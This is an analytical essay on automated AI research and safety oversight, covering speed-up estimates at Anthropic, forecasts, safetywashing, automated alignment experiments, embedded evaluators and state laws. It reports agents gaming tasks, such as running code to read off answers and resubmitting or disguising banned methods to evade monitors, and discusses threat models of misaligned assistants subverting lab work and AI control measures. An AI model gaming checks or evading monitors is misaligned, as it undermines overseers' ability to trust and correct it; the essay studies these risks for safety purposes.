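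These numbers also help explain the Slack polls. If staff really did about half of the research 12 times faster, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. The employees' answers and METR's estimate could then both be right, because they describe different things.

Based on the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That is reasonable given a central estimate so close to 2, but the confidence interval extends well below 2, and Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

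### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, builds on METR's estimate. The group asked what would follow if METR was right, and did not itself measure the acceleration at Anthropic.

In August, the AI Futures Project described its original forecasting model as predicting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be needed to reach that point. As of August, its forecasts had barely changed.

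In November the group compared METR's figures with *AI 2027* and found that AI was already speeding up research as much as it does in the scenario five months later. The group then extrapolated the trend in several ways, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Mowshowitz, who quotes the update at length in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks this is somewhat less likely than not and worries that some people are overreacting.

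The group is right to give more weight to how fast models improve than to spending or lines of code, and right that a real acceleration can compound. By Naam's rule of thumb, a model family that gains 14 points a year can handle tasks about seven times as long after twelve months. At 1.9 times that rate, the tasks would be about 40 times as long. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic's index isn't the same as Epoch AI's, but a change in slope that looks modest on a chart can move a forecast by years.

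The forecast is weaker in going from faster progress to full automation. One company's index over one year is a narrow basis for that step, and an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 would support much later dates than one of 2.1. METR was told that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions so far. A superhuman researcher would also have to do the work that people still do, including choosing which ideas to pursue, and an index of well-specified tasks gives little information about that. The forecasters regard skill at choosing ideas, or "research taste", as the main thing still limiting AI.

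### Naam's case that real work lags behind

Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to calculate the longest tasks that agents inside the labs can complete 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for tool failures.

Forecasts based on benchmark scores imply tasks of roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that reliable task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

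Forecasters had expected part of this gap. METR bases its task lengths on skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Removing that factor leaves a gap of three to four times, or about two doublings. At five points per doubling and 14 points a year, that is seven to nine months of progress. Naam would object that performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks. If so, the delay would be longer and would keep growing.

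His choice of 80% reliability greatly shortens the task length. In OpenAI's figures, agents complete 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours, so at 50% reliability the task length would be around two hours rather than 16 minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful to a researcher who can quickly recognise a good answer, but even 80% is too low for work that nobody will check.

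Changes in what people delegate also distort Naam's trend. If researchers gave their agents harder problems in October than in June, the length of task that agents could do reliably would appear to grow slowly even if the agents had improved a lot. Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, particularly from a classifier's estimates.

Still, Naam is right about the most common mistake in reading these figures, which is to assume that a model will do as well on a lab's real work as on a benchmark. Real requests are often vague, the tools break, and nobody has checked that a solution exists. METR accepts a version of this point. Its estimate rests on easily verified tasks, and it warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement.

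Naam's data can't refute METR's estimate, because he measures how reliably agents at OpenAI and Google complete tasks alone, while METR measures how fast Anthropic's models improve. Agents that fail at most long tasks can still speed up research if people use them as assistants, as the three-hour task example showed.

Naam has a second argument, which doesn't depend on task lengths. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, published in October, he estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, each improvement leads to a further one that is *r* times as large, and the total is

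1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), as long as *r* is below 1.

A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, so the feedback would add only about 11% to 25% to the original improvement and then fade. At an *r* of 0.9 it would multiply the improvement by ten, and at 1 it would never fade. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He made this estimate before METR published its findings from inside Anthropic. Those findings are a reason to think the loop may be stronger than he assumed, though a one-off rise in speed doesn't by itself show that *r* is close to 1.

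OpenAI's next reports could help decide between the two views. If the AI Futures Project is right, agents' success on four-to-eight-hour tasks should rise steeply during 2027 even if the mix of tasks stays fixed, and researchers should begin to credit agents with choosing experiments. If Naam is right, benchmark scores will keep rising, but the length of the tasks that researchers can safely leave to an agent will grow much more slowly.

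## How safety teams decide what counts as working on the risk

Safety teams have to decide now, before they know which forecast is right, which of their projects would make automated AI research less dangerous. A project can reduce the danger, only observe it, or add to it, and you can't tell which from the team's name. It helps to identify the harm and what would lead to it, then list the work that bears on that path, and then ask what each project would change.

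### The paths to harm

Google DeepMind named four main threat models for AI R&D in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. The right-hand column adds examples of work that could interrupt each one. These examples do not come from Google.

| Threat model | How the harm would come about | Work that could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation and misuse | AI makes it easier for malicious people to develop dangerous AI, and existing rules can't cope | Protecting models from theft; restricting access to the best research agents |
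| Dependence on untrusted systems | A lab relies on a capable but misaligned assistant, which subtly subverts its work | Monitoring agents; checking their code; alignment research |
| Geopolitical and economic destabilisation | Some countries or companies automate research long before others and gain too much power | Agreements between governments; wider access to the benefits |
| Progress outpacing institutions | AI improves faster than overseers and governments can respond | Limits on the pace; public reporting; quicker oversight |

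Google then identified two abilities that could lead to these harms, acceleration and automation, so it has a capability level for each. It expects them to appear together but thinks either could raise some of the risks by itself. For instance, acceleration alone could let progress outpace governments, even if people still did much of the research. Subversion depends more on how much agents do unsupervised.

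Google set its levels for automated research by overall judgement rather than by calculating how much harm would follow. For cyberattacks, it could study more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and ask experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Automated research has no such history, so a safety team can't calculate how much risk a project removes. It can still ask which path to harm the project would block, and a project that blocks none of them probably doesn't count as working on the risk.

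In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google put AI R&D under the heading "Loss of Control". The heading suits the threat from untrusted systems well but suits destabilisation less, because a country could use perfectly obedient AI researchers to dominate its neighbours.

### How the teams describe their work

The Argon report separates testing from safeguards. Testing includes Google's assessments of its capability levels, outside evaluations, and an alignment assessment that looks for cheating and overreach. Safeguards include safety training, monitoring after launch, programmes that give trusted users more access, and "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting a model in case it is misaligned. Both draw on research. Google's stealth tests, for example, grew out of research on how a misaligned model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

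Judging by its job advertisements, OpenAI divides its safety work more closely by the stages of a model's life cycle. One team works on pre-training and another on agents. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, the agent team's work includes measurement and training, and the team turns real failures into training signals meant to prevent similar ones. A group in the Alignment team studies how well people can monitor what a model is doing, especially by reading its reasoning.

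OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* says the Alignment team focuses on risks it can quantify and areas where it can make a tangible difference. That is a sensible way to choose experiments, but a team that applied it strictly might leave out much of the risk from automating AI research. Google, for example, couldn't quantify any of its four threat models for AI R&D.

Anthropic presents its alignment research as a response to the speed-up. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up when models already help develop their successors, and how people can supervise models smarter than themselves. Some of Anthropic's other safeguards address the risk more directly, such as the logs it plans to keep of its own AI development.

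Some of the work these teams call safety also makes models more useful. OpenAI's pre-training safety team wants "safer, more capable base models", according to *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*. In *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, OpenAI asks applicants to see "safety and usefulness as coupled goals". In *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, it lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a safety topic. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. This can make the model less harmful, but it also makes it a better product and research assistant.

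### Which work reduces the risk

One way to judge whether a project reduces the risk is to imagine that it succeeds completely. A monitor that catches every attempt by an agent to sabotage a training run would make the lab safer. With a perfect test of research ability, the lab would know exactly how dangerous its model is, but the model would be no less dangerous.

A test can still reduce the risk if someone acts on the result. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment, CoT Monitorability*, the company runs monitors on its largest reinforcement learning runs and uses the problems they find to improve its reward functions and training environments. When a team says its measurements inform decisions, readers can check by asking who receives them and which decision they last changed.

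The hardest question is whether the work advances safety more than general capabilities. This matters especially for automated research because a more capable model is also a better AI researcher. A safety project that makes models a little more honest and much more capable could easily increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

### The "Safetywashing" method

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to answer that question with data. They use the term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Their method is simple:

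1. Collect the scores of many models on benchmarks of general ability. For the main analysis, they used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, using a technique called principal component analysis. If *B* is the table of scores and *PC*<sub>1</sub> the list of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*<sub>1</sub>)<sub>*i*</sub>. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
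3. Give the same models a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and check whether it ranks them in the same order.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then for *n* models

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose five models have the same ranks on capability and safety, except that the top two swap places. The squared rank differences, *d*², sum to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. If the safety ranking were the exact reverse of the capability ranking, the correlation would be −100%.

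| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to oversee stronger AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
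| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, which labs have used as a measure of alignment, looks much like another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. The negative correlations are worrying for a different reason, because more capable models did worse on those measures.

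Two measures of the same property can give opposite results. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. In a simplified version with a constant confidence *c* and accuracy *a*,

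Brier score = (*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*),

and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so has perfect calibration and a score of 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time but claims only 85% has worse calibration and a much better score, 0.0575. A lab could report the second model as a safety improvement when it had mainly become more accurate.

Ren and colleagues say that people tend, out of habit, to treat anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work. They also blame incentives, since companies want to look responsible and researchers describe their projects in ways that appeal to funders.

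### Objections to the method

A correlation across models doesn't show what a technique does to one model. TruthfulQA scores may generally rise with ability, but a team could still find a way to make a given model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but they say the norms for doing so have been weak. Earlier robustness researchers proposed measures that controlled for general ability, and later studies moved away from them. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but not to dismiss a careful experiment that did hold the model constant.

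Another objection is that a safety property still matters even if more capable models have more of it. If larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, people are safer from those mistakes. Ren and colleagues reply that ordinary progress will then probably solve the problem, so safety researchers should spend their time elsewhere. Their reply is convincing if ordinary progress solves the problem soon enough, but a lab may have to rely on its agents before then.

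A low correlation proves little, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero and would be useless. Models in a sample like this also come in families and share training methods, so the 26 models provide less evidence than 26 independent ones would. The correlations date from 2024 and may have changed as labs adopted new training methods, which is why Ren and colleagues recommend checking them regularly.

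For automated research, the method's biggest limitation is that much of the relevant work has no benchmark to correlate. Nobody can rank 26 models by how well their developers protect them from theft or how quickly governments respond. The idea behind the method still helps, because a team can ask whether training a bigger model would have produced the same improvement. It usually would have if the improvement is a better research assistant, but not if it is better security for the model's weights.

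### Whether automated alignment research counts

OpenAI's strongest safety argument for automating research is that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. In its September post, OpenAI says such systems could help solve alignment, protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. If labs automate capabilities research anyway, a safety team that relies only on people will probably fall further behind.

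The main objection is that the same system speeds up all other research too. Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level of ability in ten months, safety researchers need twelve months to prepare for it, and a government needs eight months to write and enforce rules. The safety work will be two months late and the rules two months early. Now suppose agents double the speed of all research. AI will reach the dangerous level in five months and the safety work will take six, so it will be one month late. But the government will still need eight months, so its rules will be three months late. For the safety work to be ready in time, agents would have to fit twelve months of it into five, making it 2.4 times as fast, while only doubling the speed of capabilities research.

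There are reasons to expect AI to automate capabilities research before alignment research. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, score it and try again, while alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do something terrible just to see whether it would. OpenAI's November report offers a little evidence that capabilities research is ahead, though the difference may not last. One pre-training researcher credited Codex with key insights, while safety researchers credited people with all their main ideas, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also noted.

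OpenAI accepts much of this. In its September post, it says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, that it can't assume progress in safety will keep pace, and that it doesn't yet know how to get to full RSI safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concludes that confidence in monitoring, rather than capability, will increasingly set the pace of AI progress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If labs waited until they could monitor a model before building the next one, a general speed-up would be much less of a problem. But when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, most of the computing power moved to other models.

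### Mistakes that nobody notices

A different objection is that automated alignment research might produce wrong answers that look right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They argue that even if the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging anything, their research could lead a lab to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

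Research tasks can be crisp, such as writing code for an experiment, or fuzzy, such as deciding what the experiment implies about a future model. Experts can check the code, but they may disagree about the implications, and their judgement may be wrong in a consistent direction. A lab needs many of these fuzzy judgements to estimate the chance that its next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.

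People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find, because training on human approval mainly removes the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. They would produce far more research to review, and some of it might rest on arguments that nobody can follow.

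Agents that share the same weights and training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a lab has three tests, each of which would miss a scheming model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all three fail, the chance of missing it is at least 5%, which is 50 times as high. The lab could be right about how accurate each test is and still badly underestimate the chance that all three miss the model.

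In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such an error, but in alignment a lab might discover it only after releasing the model. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want agents to be reliable at hard-to-check work before labs depend on them for it. This is a strong argument against letting agents make the final safety judgement, but a weaker one against using them for alignment work that people can check.

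### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic has tried automating the kind of alignment research that is easiest to check. In the April experiment mentioned earlier, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future AI that is smarter than they are. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap between the two the training recovered:

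(trained strong model − weak model) / (best possible strong model − weak model).

Two researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on maths (94%) and, less well, on coding (47%), but it gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 on its production systems. Some agents also gamed the task. On a coding problem, one found that it could run the code and read off the answer instead of learning from the weak model.

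This is an awkward example of safety research by the standard in *Safetywashing*, because the score rises when the strong model gets more answers right. A good method could help people supervise smarter systems and also help a lab train more capable ones.

A newer experiment aims at safety more directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, they ran the following loop on a small open model:

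1. Four agents survey existing methods.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a way to train the model and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejects methods that clearly damage its general ability.
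6. The agents share the result and try again, for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, a method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The program combines these scores with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by improving results on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

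The agents improved the models on all ten problems. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), reports that they closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. On every problem, their top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

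Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also contributed ideas on seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is clearer, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

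They also tested whether a model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the audit covered just the ten problems, and the early version had already had some relevant training.

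The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance, but in a few it tried to disguise a banned plan. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to cheat would be harder to catch. They didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on alignment is harder to get. When they revised the paper, they dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

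The training methods from this experiment count as work against the risk, because they reduce specific failures and don't make the models generally more capable, as far as the tests show. The research loop is harder to classify, because if a lab replaced the safety benchmarks with RE-Bench, much the same agents could search for ways to make models better at AI research. Amazon's A-Evolve-Training already works in a similar way.

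It is best to count safety results separately from the system that produced them. Using an existing model for alignment research is work on the risk, since the model can already do research and would otherwise be used mostly for other projects. But building a more capable automated researcher is an example of the risk, even if the lab sincerely hopes the system will do alignment research. That hope would matter more if the lab reserved a fixed share of the new system's time for safety and agreed in advance not to train a successor until that work had succeeded.

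### OpenAI's 77% rise in safety work

OpenAI reports how much human effort goes into safety. In its November report, it says "documented workweeks" in Safety and Alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026. It attributes the rise to new staff and researchers who moved from other areas, and says growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July.

A workweek here is a unit of labour, so ten people working for a week make ten workweeks. The ixbt.com article reports the figure as a 77% increase in the length of each person's working week. That would turn a 40-hour week into about 71 hours, and it doesn't fit OpenAI's explanation that more people joined the work.

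The increase was the largest of any major research area in absolute terms, but we can't work out from that what share of OpenAI's research goes to safety. Suppose safety began with 100 of 1,000 workweeks and rose to 177. If nothing else grew, its share rose from 10% to about 16%. If six other areas each added 70 workweeks, its share rose only to about 12%, although safety still had the largest increase. The figure would be much more useful if OpenAI also published the starting number and the total for all research.

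The count covers documented work, so better record-keeping could raise it without anyone doing more safety work. So could a change in which projects OpenAI classifies as safety. Some of the work after July may have gone into repairing and securing OpenAI's own research systems, which is worth doing but different from finding out how to align a stronger model.

Even an accurate count of workweeks measures only human effort. OpenAI's agents ran for 11 times as many hours in October as in May, and the count doesn't show how many of those hours went to safety. It also doesn't show how much difference particular people make. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had led an influential paper on monitoring models' reasoning, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers believe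 it fired them for their safety advocacy. Losing them could set back OpenAI's work on monitoring considerably while barely changing the count.

The 77% figure is good evidence that OpenAI moved people into work it calls safety, though it isn't evidence that safety is keeping pace with capability. The timing suggests that the July incident was part of the reason for the move.

### Five invented projects

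Suppose a lab's safety team proposes these projects for next year:

- **Scorecard:** test every new model on research tasks and publish the average.
- **Permission rule:** run the same tests, but stop agents from launching large training runs without approval if their model scores above 0.7.
- **Code monitor:** have a second model read every change that agents make to the training code and hold suspicious ones for a person to check.
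- **Better colleague:** train the lab's research agent on staff ratings so that it follows instructions more closely.
- **Honesty search:** have agents look for training methods that make models lie less, using software that the pre-training team can also use.

| Project | Would success lower the risk? | Does someone act on the result? | Does it advance safety more than ability? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
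| Scorecard | Not by itself | No | Neither, unless others train on the tasks | Observes the risk |
| Permission rule | Yes | Yes, automatically | Yes | Reduces it |
| Code monitor | Yes | Yes, a person checks the code | Yes | Reduces it |
| Better colleague | A little | Yes, staff use the agent | No | Mostly adds to it |
| Honesty search | Yes | Only if the lab adopts the methods | The methods do; the software doesn't | Does both |

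The scorecard and the permission rule use the same tests. The permission rule adds one sentence of policy, which makes a difference only if the lab enforces it when the first model scores 0.71 and a deadline is close.

If the code monitor works well, the lab may come to trust it, give agents more access, and let them work longer without supervision, which could offset some of the monitor's value. The team should therefore agree beforehand how much extra access the monitor justifies.

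Making an AI agent a better colleague is the project most likely to be wrongly labeled as safety work. An agent that follows instructions will cause fewer accidents, and someone on the safety team may sincerely have proposed the project for that reason. But a bigger model would probably follow instructions better anyway, and the project's main benefit would be faster research.

Most of the honesty search project counts as work on the risk if the software stays with the safety team and the lab uses the new methods in its next model. If the pre-training team starts using the software to raise its own scores, the lab has also built another automated researcher.

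## What outsiders can check

A project can count as building an AI researcher because a pre-training team has borrowed the safety team's software, and outsiders will rarely know whether that has happened. The table ranks the evidence outsiders can get, from weakest to strongest. The numbers refer to the six questions: the stated aim (1), changes to the model (2), use of the output (3), ownership (4), what a higher score triggers (5), and how long the work lasts and what it costs (6).

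| Evidence | Helps with | How a lab could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | 1 | Talk about its motive, or pick a definition of RSI that it doesn't meet |
| Job advertisements | 1, 4 | Hire for one project and move people to another |
| Papers | 1, 2 | Publish only what it doesn't mind competitors knowing |
| Safety reports | 5, sometimes 3 | Choose easy tests and redact the awkward parts |
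| Compute records | 6, sometimes 2 | Label training as evaluation |
| Staff testimony | All six, for projects the person knows | Limit who knows what, or punish people who talk |
| Evaluators inside the company | All six, within their scope | Agree to a scope that leaves out the important projects |

Public statements are better evidence when a company can get into legal trouble over them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so the filing is a better guide to Anthropic's plans than Amodei's call.

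If a lab's job advertisements don't mention automating AI research, that is only weak evidence that the lab isn't doing it, as MiniMax's advertisements showed. Papers are the best source on how a system works, but they often leave out what happened to it afterwards. For example, Amazon's paper on A-Evolve-Training describes the whole loop but doesn't show whether Amazon uses it for its main models.

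Readers have more reason to trust a safety report after someone outside the company has checked it against private evidence. METR did this for Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark which of its conclusions depended on this material, so that readers would know which parts they have to take on trust.

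METR has also compared companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report examines the risk that misaligned agents pose inside the companies, which is only part of the risk from automated research.

Compute records could show that a so-called test used 160,000 GPU-hours, but outsiders almost never see those records. When a company does publish compute figures, it chooses the categories. For example, OpenAI's September figures sort GPU use by class of model, so they can't show how much went to training research agents.

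Staff can answer questions that no document covers, such as whether anyone took a safety threshold seriously. California's law on frontier AI, described below, protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person at the company. It doesn't list journalists among those recipients. An engineer who knows only that a lab trains models on research tasks may have nothing to report, because such training is legal.

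Lawsuits can also make internal records public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the case is about safety failures, so any records it produces may reveal little about automated research.

### METR at Anthropic

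Since October 2026, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

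Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and details of model architecture. It worries that architecture details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share these details when the stakes justify it. This exception matters for automated research because an agent's most important contribution might be a change to the architecture.

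METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

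This remit covers automated research, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic's acceleration shows that the company will let METR study it. Anthropic's public statements leave unclear whether it specifically trains Claude on research tasks, and the embedded team is also well placed to find that out.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* describes a six-person team that Anthropic compares to the examiners regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," noting that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who runs another security firm, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been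 asking for.

Krell is right that six people can't check everything. They could establish that a particular training run includes research tasks, but would find it much harder to show that no team in the company is doing such training. A finding that it is happening will therefore be more reliable than an assurance that it isn't.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

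| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, monitoring records | One run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
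| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these scopes explicitly covers automated research. Apollo's comes closest, because Apollo will check whether models have tried to subvert anything during internal use. Apollo and METR will also see training records, so they could learn whether OpenAI trains its models on research tasks. That would answer the second question, but they haven't agreed to assess it, so the public may never learn the answer.

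OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up study for early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. The study could help answer the fifth question, at least for alignment tests.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

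Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may withhold material for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

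All three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise and say it makes it easy to hide things. They have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their criticism about access. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and the projects worthwhile, though he notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That comparison seems fair, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

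### What California, New York and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

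The law doesn't mention automated AI research. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A lab that had automated all its research would have to report this only if it came up in an assessment of those dangers. Progress too fast for governments to keep up with wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk by itself.

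Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. A company could use a model internally for a year to build its successor without publishing that report.

The most useful provision may be the one requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework includes a threshold for automated research, ignoring that threshold breaks the law. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

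New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It copies much of California's law, including the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. But under the New York State Legislature's text, a new state office must agree to any alternative reporting schedule and can share the summaries with other government bodies. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

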